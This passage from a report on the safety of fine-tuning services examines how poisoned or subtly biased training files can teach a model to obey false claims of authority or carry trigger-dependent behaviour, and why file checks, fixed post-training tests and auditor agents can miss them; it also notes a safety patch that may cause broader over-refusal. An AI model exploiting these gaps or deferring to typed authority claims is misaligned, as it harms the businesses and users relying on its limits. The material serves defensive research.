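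The constant k sets the strength of the effect, and the weights don't change. The researchers used training sets that looked unrelated to a preference but were designed to instil it. Keyword searches and GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in them. The table gives the share of answers in which Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
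| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK were close. The prediction for Reagan got the direction right but missed most of the change, and the one for New York got the direction wrong. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also nearly eliminated the preference for New York, so something other than the planted bias was probably responsible. The researchers reported the best result across a range of values for k, and a provider might not know which value to use for a new file. They also tested sets containing only biased examples, while the store's false claims are mixed with ordinary chats.

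The prediction is appealing because it is faster than training. For the panda data, it took 449 seconds on one processor, compared with 2,519 for training. Across the experiments, the researchers report that it took about 20% of the computing time for fine-tuning.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to read the data. Its system estimates the probability that training on a file will noticeably increase a particular failure, such as sycophancy, in a particular model. GPT-5, with tools for sampling and searching the file, first reports any patterns that might corrupt the model. A second step scores how consistently the file encourages each failure. A logistic regression then estimates the probability from four signals: the score for the failure in question, the highest score for any failure, how often the failure in question appeared after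 training on other files, and how often the model shows it before training.

The researchers built the system using data from 12 weaker models and tested it on 5 stronger ones, with training files it had not seen. Its AUROC was 0.801, which means that for a random pair of cases, one in which the failure increased and one in which it didn't, the system had about an 80% chance of giving the first a higher probability. Guessing would score 0.5. Frontier models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked directly for a forecast, so a provider can't rely on asking a strong chatbot whether a file is safe.

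On a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes, the system was right 69.7% of the time, but most files sent to a fine-tuning service are probably harmless. If 100 of 10,000 files were harmful and the system classified 69.7% of each kind correctly, it would catch about 70 harmful files and wrongly flag about 3,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its flags would be correct. A higher threshold for flagging would reduce the false alarms but let more harmful files through.

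The auditor also samples only 100 to 200 rows of a 1,000-row file. If 10 rows contained false claims and the auditor read 150 rows at random, it would have about a 20% chance of missing all 10. Its search tools would lower that risk if the claims to search for were known.

Chen and colleagues then used the forecasts to help a classifier find individual bad rows, including some that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter had missed. Removing suspicious rows from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations, often reduced misalignment on multiple-choice questions. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, misaligned behaviour increased by an average of 0.09 with this filtering and 0.13 without it, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The research covered only files of 1,000 examples, and OpenAI helped fund it.

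### Legitimate files that fail

Automatic checks can block work that depends on harmful text. In a post on Microsoft's support forum, *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) described a training file that Azure had rejected for violence. The error message gave the figure 70, apparently the number of flagged lines. The file was for a classifier that needed the flagged examples, so they couldn't be deleted. Ayala's organisation already had permission to modify the content filters on its deployed models and asked whether it could do the same for the training check, which Microsoft's published rules don't allow.

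In a typical training file for a classifier that detects violent text, the violent text is in the prompt and the answer is a short label. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write the label, so such a file is much less dangerous than one with violent answers. A check that scored answers separately from prompts might accept it. But to catch false claims of authority, a check would have to consider the prompt and answer together, because the prompt contains the claim and the answer grants the request.

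Other customers complain that the checks are inconsistent or unexplained. Cohen (2024) reported in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* that Azure rejected a file for violence, although OpenAI's public moderation tool had not flagged it. A customer wrote in the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked* that OpenAI accepted a dataset for GPT-3.5 but rejected it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models. Another objected in *Fine tuning is almost impossible* that OpenAI's message didn't identify the reason or the offending line.

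These anecdotes can't establish a false positive rate, because forum readers couldn't inspect the files and customers whose files pass have little reason to post. A clean result from the public moderation tool doesn't prove that a rejection was wrong. If OpenAI's training check also considers what the answers would teach, it could reasonably reject a file in which no single line looks harmful.

More whole-file checking would probably lead to more complaints of this kind. When the problem is a pattern across 200 examples, the provider cannot point to a single line. It could describe the pattern, which would help an honest customer fix the file but might also help a dishonest one disguise the pattern.

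### Privacy limits on inspection

The store's chats may contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, and a hospital's training file could contain medical histories. Inspecting a file more closely can therefore intrude on people's privacy, even if the file turns out to be harmless.

Microsoft runs its evaluations in a private workspace for each customer, in the same geographic area as the customer's Azure service. For these evaluations, it stores no training data, only the verdict on whether the customer can deploy the model. If Microsoft later discovered a new kind of harmful file, it couldn't tell from those verdicts which earlier files had the same pattern.

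Microsoft also says it doesn't use customer data to train shared models. If that promise covers safety classifiers, the company can't train a shared detector of authority claims on files customers upload. It would need invented examples or files that customers had agreed to share.

Automated checks of the whole file could fit within these limits, since an auditor like the one in *Alignment Forecasting* could run inside the private workspace and return only a score. Appeals are harder, because a reviewer might have to read some of a customer's 200 administrator chats to tell whether they come from a real help desk. The provider could first ask how administrators sign in and where the training examples record it. An honest customer could answer without revealing any chats, though the provider would still need a way to verify the answer.

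## Training methods that limit what user examples can change

A provider that can't tell which of the store's 200 chats are dishonest can still limit what the model learns from them. The provider runs the training program, so it can strengthen the model before the customer's file arrives, change how the program uses the file, or repair the customer's copy of the model afterwards.

Researchers usually test these defences by training a model on openly harmful examples, often mixed with ordinary ones, and measuring how often its answers are harmful. Papers use different test questions and automatic judges, so their figures aren't comparable. Most also measure accuracy on the customer's task, because a provider could prevent all the damage by not training the model.

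### Making the model resistant in advance

In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), Akram, Yenugu and colleagues at the University of Louisville combine two earlier defences, Vaccine and Booster, in a method they call VaccineBooster. They apply it during the provider's own safety training, before any customer is involved. Vaccine disturbs the model's activations during refusal training, so that the model learns to refuse even when later training shifts those activations. Booster simulates an attack on the weights.

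For the simulation, let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers at the current weights θ. The program takes a trial step toward giving those answers:

θ′ = θ − ε · g_h / |g_h|

Here ε is the length of the step. The program measures the harmful gradient again at θ′, calls it g′_h, and restores the original weights. It then updates the model with the combined gradient

g = g_s + λ(g_h − g′_h)

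where g_s is the gradient on the provider's safety examples, computed with Vaccine's disturbance, and λ sets the strength of the Booster part. The term in brackets is roughly the slope of the progress that the trial step made, so moving the weights against it makes such steps less effective. If one step used to cut the loss on harmful answers from 3.0 to 2.4, it might later cut it only to 2.9, and a customer's harmful examples would change the model more slowly.

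The evidence for the combination is weak, as the researchers acknowledge. They prepared Llama-2-7B with 5,000 refusals and 1,000 harmful examples, then attacked it with 500 harmful examples and no ordinary data. Each version had refused all ten test prompts before the attack. Afterwards the combined version refused two, Vaccine alone three and Booster alone five. A moderation tool rated the combined version's answers the least harmful, but that version refused four prompts instead of two when the researchers repeated its run. They didn't test an undefended model or measure task accuracy, so the experiment can't show how much the method helps.

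Booster has done better in a larger test. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, trained Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, of which 20% were harmful and the rest were school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Booster cut the harmfulness rate from 23.9% to 9.1%, and accuracy on the mathematics rose from 10.9% to 16.3%. But when the share of harmful examples stayed at 20%, the harmfulness rate with Booster was 1.6% after training on 500 examples and 44.5% after 2,500. Preparing a model in advance is convenient because the provider does it once for all customers, but a customer can weaken the protection by training on a larger file.

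### Mixing in safety examples

During customer training, the simplest defence is to add the provider's own examples of harmful requests and refusals. Write x_s and y_s for the prompt and answer in a safety example, and x_u and y_u for those in a customer's example. The program minimises the average of

α · [−log p(y_s | x_s)] + (1 − α) · [−log p(y_u | x_u)]

where α sets the importance of the safety examples. A 2024 method called Lisa alternates between the two kinds of data every few steps and penalises the weights for moving too far from where they were.

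In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of defence with two others. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 openly harmful examples and tested it on the 330 harmful requests from 2023. The original model had a harmfulness rate of 1.5%.

| Defence during training | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 97.6% | 100% |
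| Safety examples mixed in | 25.4% | 36.3% | 64.7% |
| Lisa | 12.0% | 26.5% | 55.8% |
| Secret prompt (BackdoorAlign) | 10.0% | 15.4% | 46.3% |
| First-token method (DeepAlign) | 4.6% | 10.8% | 26.4% |

Every defence helped but weakened as training continued. The gradients from customer data and safety data often pointed in opposing directions, even when the customer data was harmless. Adding the two losses therefore produces a compromise, and longer training on the customer's task pulls the model further from its original behaviour. The best value of α also varied by task, with a fairly wide usable range for coding and a narrow one for mathematics, which would make α difficult to set for a provider with thousands of customers.

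Ordinary safety examples might do little to counter the effect of the store's ten dishonest chats. As in the toy model, training on refusals of requests that include no claim of authority could fail to reduce the model's extra willingness to comply when a request does include one. The provider would also need examples in which the model declines a request that comes with a false claim.

### A secret prompt that only the provider adds

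Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment (BackdoorAlign), which Wang, Li and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024, ties safe behaviour to a phrase that the customer has never seen. The technique comes from backdoor attacks, which use a trigger phrase to cause misbehaviour, but here the provider chooses the phrase and uses it to trigger caution.

The provider first writes a secret prompt, t, and puts it in front of the harmful request in each of its safety examples. It then mixes these examples into the customer's file and trains on

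α · [−log p(y_s | t, x_s)] + (1 − α) · [−log p(y_u | x_u)]

This method differs from ordinary mixing only in its use of t. Once the customer's copy is deployed, the provider's software adds t to every request before the model reads it. The customer's examples don't contain t, so they don't directly train the model to comply when t is present.

The toy model can illustrate this with one more parameter, s, which is added to the score only when the secret is in the context. After training on false claims, the model complied with 95% of people who made a claim, which corresponds to a total score of 2.94. If the provider's examples brought s to −6.94, the score with the secret would be −4 and compliance would fall to 1.8%. Without the secret, compliance would still be 95%. Real safety examples would probably change the other parameters too. The unsafe behaviour remains in the weights, so the provider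 has to host the copy itself and make sure that every request to the model includes the secret.

In the table above, the secret prompt reduced the harmfulness rate from 95.5% to 10.0% after 5 epochs, but only from 100% to 46.3% after 20. That experiment had no ordinary task on which to measure accuracy. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) measures accuracy on such a task, using a file with no harmful examples to teach a model to write database queries in SQL.

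| Model and defence | Harmfulness rate | Score on SQL task | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, none | 15.4% | 99.4 | 45.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, secret prompt | 6.9% | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4.1, none | 12.4% | 100.0 | 86.4 |
| GPT-4.1, secret prompt | 3.9% | 98.4 | 84.3 |

The method lowered Llama-2's score by about eight points on the task the customer wanted it to learn, and GPT-4.1's by less than two. These figures, like most comparisons in this field, come from researchers proposing a competing defence, so a more carefully tuned version of the method might do better.

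The secret prompt also partly addresses the problem of typed claims of authority, because an impostor can't write text that only the provider knows or remove it from the context.

An ordinary user who learned the secret would gain little. The software would still add it to every request, and typing it again would presumably just repeat the cue for caution. A customer who knows the secret and can submit another training file is a greater danger, because examples that pair the secret with compliance would teach the model to stop treating it as a cue for caution. The provider could search files for the exact text, which is much easier than recognising a false claim, but the search might miss altered versions. Using a different secret for each copy would keep one leak from affecting every customer.

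A leak is plausible, because the model reads the secret with every request and might repeat it to someone. Changing the secret would require more training, since the weights link caution to the old one.

A leak would be much worse if a provider used a secret to grant permissions, for example to unlock larger refunds. Anyone who learned the secret could type it and gain those permissions. A marker that typed text can never produce, like the ones that separate roles, would be safer, because users couldn't create it even if they knew what it looked like.

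### Protecting the first tokens of an answer

Since safety training mainly affects how an answer begins, Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed in 2024 that providers penalise changes to the probabilities of the first few tokens. The penalty is weaker later in the answer, which leaves the model freer to learn the customer's facts and style. They also proposed training models to refuse after a harmful answer has begun. For the last row of their comparison, Zhang, Ma and colleagues give a description that matches the first proposal but a formula that matches the second.

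The penalty was less effective in a test with mixed data. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. When the ordinary data were mathematics problems, the penalty lowered the harmfulness rate from 27.6% to 17.6%, and accuracy rose from 64.7% to 67.6%. With film reviews to label as positive or negative, harmfulness fell only from 34.2% to 29.3%, and accuracy dropped from 94.5% to 87.8%.

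The film-review result makes sense if the penalty restrains whatever the customer is teaching at the start of an answer, because a one-word label has little beyond its start. The result was similar when the model had to sort news articles into four categories, with accuracy falling from 90.3% to 84.1%.

### Reducing the influence of harmful examples

Another approach is to keep every example in the file but let the suspicious ones change the model less. Antibody, the method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, estimates how suspicious an example is by comparing the answer in the file with a standard refusal. For example i in a batch, with prompt xᵢ and answer yᵢ, it computes

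rᵢ = log[ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) / p(y_r | xᵢ) ]
wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ)

where y_r is the refusal, τ controls how sharply the weights differ, and the sum covers all the examples in the batch. (These weights are multipliers on the examples, separate from the model's own weights.) The update is then

θ_new = θ − η Σᵢ wᵢ ∇Lᵢ(θ)

with learning rate η and loss Lᵢ on example i. If the model would much rather refuse a request than give the answer in the file, r is low and the example has little effect. In a batch of two examples with scores of 2 and −2 and τ = 1, the first gets about 98% of the influence and the second about 2%.

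The scores are useful only while the model still prefers to refuse harmful requests, so Antibody also includes safety training before the customer's file arrives. This training makes the gradients of harmful examples smaller and teaches the model to refuse even after a simulated harmful update. In the mathematics test with 20% harmful data, shrinking these gradients cut the harmfulness rate from 23.9% to 13.0%. Adding the weights lowered it to 4.4%, and adding the refusal training lowered it to 1.2%.

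| Defence on Llama-2-7B, 20% harmful data | Harmfulness rate | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Vaccine | 23.6% | 11.7% |
| Lisa | 5.9% | 9.2% |
| Booster | 9.1% | 16.3% |
| Antibody | 1.2% | 15.1% |

With Antibody, the harmfulness rate changed little as the share of harmful data increased. It was 1.0% with no harmful data and 1.3% with 25%, compared with 2.1% and 27.9% without the defence. Accuracy was higher with the defence in both cases. Tests on Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B gave similar harmfulness rates for mathematics.

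But Antibody was much less effective when the ordinary data consisted of varied instructions from the AlpacaEval collection. It cut harmfulness from 39.5% to 24.2%, while Lisa reached 11.4%. The researchers ran that test just once and trained for 100 epochs instead of 20, so the type of data may not be the cause. The result is still worrying for a store, because its support chats probably resemble varied instructions more than mathematics problems.

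Antibody also adds about 12 minutes to a fine-tuning job that would otherwise take 16, and it fails at high learning rates. A provider that used it would probably have to limit the learning rates customers can choose.

Surgery, from Liu and colleagues, changes how the model's attention heads behave. These are components that determine how much each token's processing draws on other tokens. Many heads give a large share of their attention to one token, often the first, which researchers call an attention sink. For each head h, Surgery computes

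d_h = q_h(harmful) − q_h(refusal)

where q_h is the average attention that the other tokens give the sink. The first value comes from harmful requests with harmful answers, and the second from harmful requests with refusals. The researchers noticed that more heads had a positive d_h after training on a larger share of harmful data. The program therefore minimises

L(θ) + λ · (1/H) Σ_h max(0, d_h)

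Here L(θ) is the loss on the customer's file, H is the number of heads, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only to heads with a positive d_h.

When 10% of the mathematics fine-tuning data was harmful, Surgery reduced the harmfulness rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 27.6% to 8.9%, compared with 14.8% for Lisa and 17.6% for the first-token penalty. Accuracy rose from 64.7% to 68.5%. With 20% harmful data, harmfulness fell from 28.0% to 9.3%. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, harmfulness fell from 27.3% to 11.3% with 10% harmful data, and accuracy fell by one point.

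The explanation is less certain than these results because the paper contradicts itself about whether switching off the heads with a positive d_h made the model safer or more harmful. The strength setting, λ, also matters. Raising it from 300 to 500 almost doubled the Qwen model's harmfulness rate.

Safety-preserving fine-tuning, a more direct method from Zhang, Ma and colleagues, removes the part of an update that conflicts with safety. At each step, the program computes the gradient on the customer's data, g_u, and the gradient on one safety example, g_s. The two conflict if their dot product is negative. In a simplified version with two weights, if g_s is (1, 0) and g_u is (−3, 4), the dot product is −3, so the program removes the first component of g_u and updates the model with (0, 4). The full method does this for several directions in each block of weights.

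On the 100 harmful examples, this kept Llama-3.1's harmfulness rate at 1.9% after 5 epochs, lower than with any defence in the earlier table. On ordinary mathematics data, it lowered the rate from 7.6% to zero, while accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.7%. The safety gradient is concentrated in a few directions and the customer's task gradients spread across many, which is probably why accuracy falls so little when the program removes those few.

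### Repairing the customer copy afterwards

A provider can also let the customer's training run normally and then train the resulting copy of the model a little more. Zhang, He and colleagues reported in January 2026 that a single safety example can be enough to repair a damaged copy. They trained the copy for 10 epochs on a question about how to get around security checks, paired with a short refusal.

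To find a good example, they looked for one that would restore the original model's behaviour on harmful requests without disturbing what the customer had taught it. Let θ₀ be the original weights, θ* the weights after customer training, and θ_e the weights after further training on candidate example e. The best candidate has the lowest value of

D_harm(θ₀ ‖ θ_e) + D_task(θ* ‖ θ_e)

Each D is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers of two versions of the model. The first D is measured on harmful requests and the second on the customer's task. The full objective also includes a term for the number of examples, but this term is constant when the provider selects one example. The researchers had 256 candidates.

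They tested the patch on copies trained with identity-shifting examples.

| Model | Original harmfulness rate | After identity training | After the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 84.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 23.6% | 81.8% | 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 90.3% | 9.7% |

This test included no ordinary task. When the researchers instead added 100 harmful examples to the mathematics data, the patch cut Llama-3.1's harmfulness rate from 93.6% to zero and left its accuracy at 84.7%. The patch also worked when the harmful file included the patch's own question with a harmful answer, which a customer who knew about the patch might add. On GPT-4.1, after the SQL training, the patch lowered harmfulness from 12.4% to zero and the task score from 100 to 99.8. That run needed ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's service accepts.

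One example can do so much because different refusals push the weights in similar directions. In Llama-3.1, 20 directions accounted for 92% of the safety gradient, measured by squared size. The choice of example still matters. On a Llama-2-7B-Chat copy with a harmfulness rate of 95.2%, two general examples cut the rate to zero, while a refusal about malware left it at 16.4%. Using many safety examples added little protection and noticeably lowered task scores.

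All three models in the table ended up with lower harmfulness rates than they had originally, which suggests that the patch makes models more likely to refuse requests in general. The mathematics and SQL scores wouldn't show whether a model had started declining harmless requests that sound risky. Since customers can train an existing copy again, the provider would have to repeat the patch after every training job.

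### Applying the defences to authority claims

Identity-shifting examples are the closest available substitute for false claims of authority. Both the patch and the first-token penalty from Qi, Panda and colleagues have been tested on them. The results above for the other defences come from data that was either openly harmful or ordinary.

| Defence | Training data in the main tests | Models |
|---|---|---|
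| VaccineBooster | Harmful only | Llama-2-7B |
| Secret prompt, in later comparisons | Harmful only; ordinary only | Open models of 7 to 8 billion weights; GPT-4.1 |
| Antibody | Ordinary data with 0–25% harmful | Llama-2-7B, Qwen-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B |
| Surgery | Ordinary data with 0–20% harmful | Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-14B |
| Safety-preserving fine-tuning | Harmful only; ordinary only | Open models of 7 to 8 billion weights |
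| One-example patch | Harmful, ordinary, mixed and identity-shifting | Mostly open models of 7 to 8 billion weights; GPT-4.1 |

None of these papers reports that a commercial provider uses its method. The GPT-4.1 results are the closest to a real service, but outside researchers obtained them through OpenAI's API, where they could add examples or run another job but couldn't alter the training program.

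These methods all use refusals of harmful requests as their examples of safe behaviour, but the store's oversized refund isn't harmful. Antibody might give the ten dishonest chats full influence, because the model has no strong tendency to refuse refunds. If approving a refund didn't conflict with refusing to help someone get around security checks, safety-preserving fine-tuning would remove nothing.

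A provider could write safety examples in which the model declines claims of authority to change the provider's own limits. Nobody can unlock OpenAI's root rules by claiming to work for OpenAI, so such examples would be correct for every customer. Refund limits are harder to cover because each store sets its own. Training the model to distrust administrators in general would also make it work badly for the IT help desk, where all the users are administrators. The provider could instead use pairs of examples with the same request, and train the model to grant it when the developer message contains a sign-in record and decline it when there is only a typed claim.

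## Testing the trained model and looking for patterns across jobs

After the store's 200 chats pass the text checks, the provider trains a customer copy of the model on them. The provider can then test the copy by asking it questions before anyone else uses it, which is more direct than predicting from the file what the copy will learn. The results depend heavily on which questions the provider thinks to ask.

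### OpenAI's and Azure's tests after training

OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 safety categories, which include hate, violence, sexual content, propaganda, help with illicit acts and advice that breaks its policies. If the test failures in any category exceed its fixed threshold, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories were responsible. It suggests that the customer use those results to decide what to fix before training again.

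Azure's test simulates a conversation with the copy and looks for harmful answers in the same four categories as its data check. If harmful answers exceed an acceptable rate, the customer can't deploy the copy and doesn't pay for the training run. Microsoft tests the base models the same way. A Microsoft note on the safety evaluations it offers customers describes a similar design, in which one version of GPT-4o writes hostile test messages and another labels the risk in each answer from very low to high. The fine-tuning test may differ in its details.

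Neither list has a category for obeying people who have no right to give orders. A copy that approves a $400 refund for anyone who claims to be the manager would pass both tests, because a refund is neither violent nor hateful. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations, which suits the store because it knows its refund limit. The store will need a tool other than OpenAI's Evals dashboard, though, because OpenAI is closing it on November 30, 2026 and sending customers to Promptfoo.

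Chance also affects whether a copy passes a threshold. Suppose a provider asks 100 questions per category and blocks any copy that fails more than 5 in a category. A copy that answers badly 3% of the time has about an 8% chance of failing any one category. If it is equally weak in all 13 categories and the results are independent, it has a 67% chance of failing at least one. For a copy with a 1% rate, that chance is below 1%. Moderately safe copies could therefore fail one day and pass the next with no change in the training file.

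Sometimes a fine-tuned model fails a safety test because of a fault on the provider's side. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a copy of GPT-4.1 mini trained to plan data analysis had failed OpenAI's safety evaluations, although an earlier copy trained on the same file with the same settings had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again.

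### Conditions that a fixed test leaves out

A fixed test puts the same questions to every copy. This makes the results comparable, but the questions probably won't include the particular phrase or claim that one copy has learned to respond to. Let q be the share of test questions that include the learned condition, h₁ the copy's harmfulness rate when the condition is present, and h₀ its rate otherwise. The test measures

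h = q·h₁ + (1 − q)·h₀

In the 2023 experiment with a fixed phrase, h₁ was 63.3% and h₀ was 4.2%. A test without the phrase would give a result of 4.2%. Even if 5% of the questions happened to include it, the result would be only 7.2%, so the copy would still pass if the threshold were 10%.

A provider could instead ask each question twice, once with an authority claim and once without, and report the two rates separately. It would do the same with the original model, to see how much the difference had grown. The table applies this to the toy model with two parameters.

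| Version of the toy model | Compliance without a claim | Compliance with a claim | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0 points |
| After training on false claims | 37.1% | 95.0% | 57.9 points |
| After further training on refusals that involve no claim | 1.8% | 37.1% | 35.3 points |

Asking both ways would expose the third version, which an ordinary safety test would miss.

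If a question breaks the provider's top-level rules, any answer the model gives only because of a claim of authority is a mistake, whatever the customer's business. But the provider must choose which claims to test. Testing a claim to work for OpenAI might not expose a copy that had learned to obey hospital administrators, and covering every role would require many times more test runs.

### An auditor that chooses its own tests

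Reading the training file first would narrow that list. Egler and colleagues built an AI agent that does this with Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model. They gave it access to the training file, the original model and the fine-tuned one, and asked it to rate how dangerous the fine-tuning job was from 0 to 10. They chose Sonnet over the larger Opus 4 because Opus's safeguards made it refuse to handle some of the material.

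The auditor can read the file one example at a time or request a summary of the whole file compiled by other models. It can ask both models the same question and compare their answers. It can also run the 330 harmful requests from 2023, either in their standard form or adapted to what it has found in the file, and it can write and run code. It uses these tools in any order until it has enough evidence to give a score. The provider then flags every job that scores at or above a chosen threshold.

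Summaries matter when bad examples are rare, because an auditor that reads only a sample of the file may miss them all. In the experiments, the auditor tended to miss a small number of adversarial examples in a large file, but found them with the summary tool.

Egler's team tested the auditor on 13 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, all fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Eight were adversarial, and the researchers confirmed that each one gave harmful answers under the right conditions, though several looked fairly safe on the standard questions. The five benign versions were trained on everyday instructions, general helpful answers, data about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. The auditor examined every version 20 times with each set of tools, so each set was used in 160 audits of adversarial versions and 100 of benign ones.

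The table shows the share of adversarial audits that the auditor flagged at three false positive rates, along with the AUROC for each set of tools.

| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
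| Data, questions and standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Data, questions and summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark and summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All of the previous row, plus code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

Asking questions without having seen the file was almost useless, because the auditor didn't know what to ask. At a 1% false positive rate, the standard benchmark alone detected 19.4% of the adversarial audits, and the data alone detected 23.1%. The full set of tools detected 56.2%.

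More tools didn't always help. The full set had a lower AUROC than the training data alone, and its detection rate fell from 56.2% to 6.2% when the researchers allowed no false positives. With just the training data, questions and the adapted benchmark, the rate fell only from 47.7% to 45.3%. That smaller set seems safer for a provider, although its highest detection rate is lower.

The auditor could often explain what it had found. For the version trained on identity-shifting examples, it recognised from the file that the training taught absolute obedience, then confirmed this by questioning the model in the same style. This is encouraging for detecting authority claims, which would also be visible in the file. But none of the 13 versions had trained on users who falsely claimed to be administrators, and the auditor's instructions asked about harmful answers. An auditor with those instructions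 could notice the store's managers in the file, test the trained copy, get the oversized refund from it and still reasonably give a low score. The provider would have to ask the auditor to look for permissions that the developer message doesn't grant.

### Legitimate jobs that score high

Some of the benign versions got high scores for defensible reasons. The Kashmiri version occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very helpfully or coherently. The teaching examples could help someone who wanted insecure code. The protein version, however, got high scores because the auditor mistook its training data for false medical information.

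A more capable auditor might raise more of these alarms. The experiments with Alpaca and Dolly showed that ordinary training can weaken refusals slightly, and an auditor that is good at writing hostile questions can find those weaknesses. It might get harmful answers from a model that nobody had tampered with. Comparing the copy with the original model helps, because the provider can disregard a weakness that both share.

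Egler's team also tested a lead auditor that received reports from ten other auditors, could read their full transcripts, and then did its own investigation. When it could only inspect the data and question both models, it detected 49.4% of adversarial audits with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor with the same tools. Combining the reports probably helps because individual auditors sometimes focus too much on a few examples and give the same job quite different scores.

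The results also depended on the choice of model. With the data and questions, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of adversarial audits at a 1% false positive rate, close to Sonnet's 20.3%, while Qwen 2.5 72B mostly failed to draw out the harmful behaviour. All three are old models by late 2026, and a current one might do considerably better, though the people trying to mislead it might too. The researchers' attempts to distract the auditor failed, but they expect a sophisticated adversary could succeed.

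A single audit with the data and questions took several minutes and cost about $1, less than 1% of the $120 the researchers paid for an average fine-tuning job. The ten reports for the lead auditor would cost about $10, not counting the lead auditor's own work. The other tools add to the cost, but computing probably won't be the main expense.

### How many alarms would be correct

The 1% false positive rate in the experiment comes from one false alarm in the 100 benign audits that the researchers ran with the full set of tools, at a threshold of 9. By a standard calculation, if the audits were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%. That range is too narrow, because the 100 audits covered only five benign models. Twenty audits of the same Kashmiri copy are little evidence of how the auditor would treat a hospital's file or the IT help desk's.

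If the 1% figure is right, a provider would still get far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 1 fine-tuning job in 1,000 is adversarial and the provider runs 100,000 jobs. Of the 100 adversarial jobs, the auditor flags about 56. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 legitimate jobs, or 999:

share of correct alarms = 56 / (56 + 999) ≈ 5%

The result depends heavily on how common adversarial jobs are.

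| Adversarial jobs | Correct alarms in 100,000 jobs | False alarms | Adversarial jobs missed | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 562 | 990 | 438 | 36% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 56 | 999 | 44 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.6% |

If 1 in 1,000 jobs is adversarial, blocking every flagged job would stop about 18 honest customers for each dishonest one. Having a person review each of the 1,055 alarms for half an hour instead would take about 530 hours, or 13 weeks of full-time work, and 44 adversarial jobs would still get through. The review may still be worthwhile, because about one in every 19 flagged jobs would be adversarial, compared with one in every 1,000 jobs overall.

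For half the alarms to be correct at this base rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.056% with no loss of detection. Demonstrating that would take more than 5,000 benign audits without a false alarm, preferably on thousands of different files. The lead auditor's perfect record covers far too few audits. If it had no false alarms in 100 benign audits, its actual false positive rate could still be about 3%, and then fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

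Repeating the same audit does little to confirm an alarm, just as a shopper's tenth claim to be the manager adds little to her first. If the auditor mistook the protein data for bad medical advice once, it will probably do so again. A second check is more useful if it relies on different evidence, such as the model's internal activations or how people later use the fine-tuned copy.

### Detection methods from 2026

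*CANARY* (2026) looks for that different kind of evidence. It addresses files in which perhaps 1% to 5% of examples are harmful, too few for the resulting behaviour to show up in ordinary test answers. The method runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and subtracts their activations:

Δ(x) = h_new(x) − h_old(x)

Here h(x) is the set of activations on prompt x. A sparse autoencoder trained on the original model then separates changes in safety-related features from changes in style. The check should be quick because neither model has to generate an answer and nobody has to label examples as harmful or safe. It requires access to the activations, which a provider has but an outside auditor usually doesn't.

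Whether this would catch a false claim of authority depends on the prompts and the features. If no prompt includes such a claim, the relevant change might never appear in Δ. If the autoencoder has no feature for deference, the filter could discard the change as stylistic.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) works without the training file. The auditor can query both models and see the probabilities they give to possible next tokens. The five most likely tokens at each position are enough for the first stage. The auditor also has a list of candidate tasks, each with a fixed set of prompts, but doesn't know which tasks the customer trained on or which one someone tampered with. The auditor tries to find the affected task and then the answers that contain the planted content.

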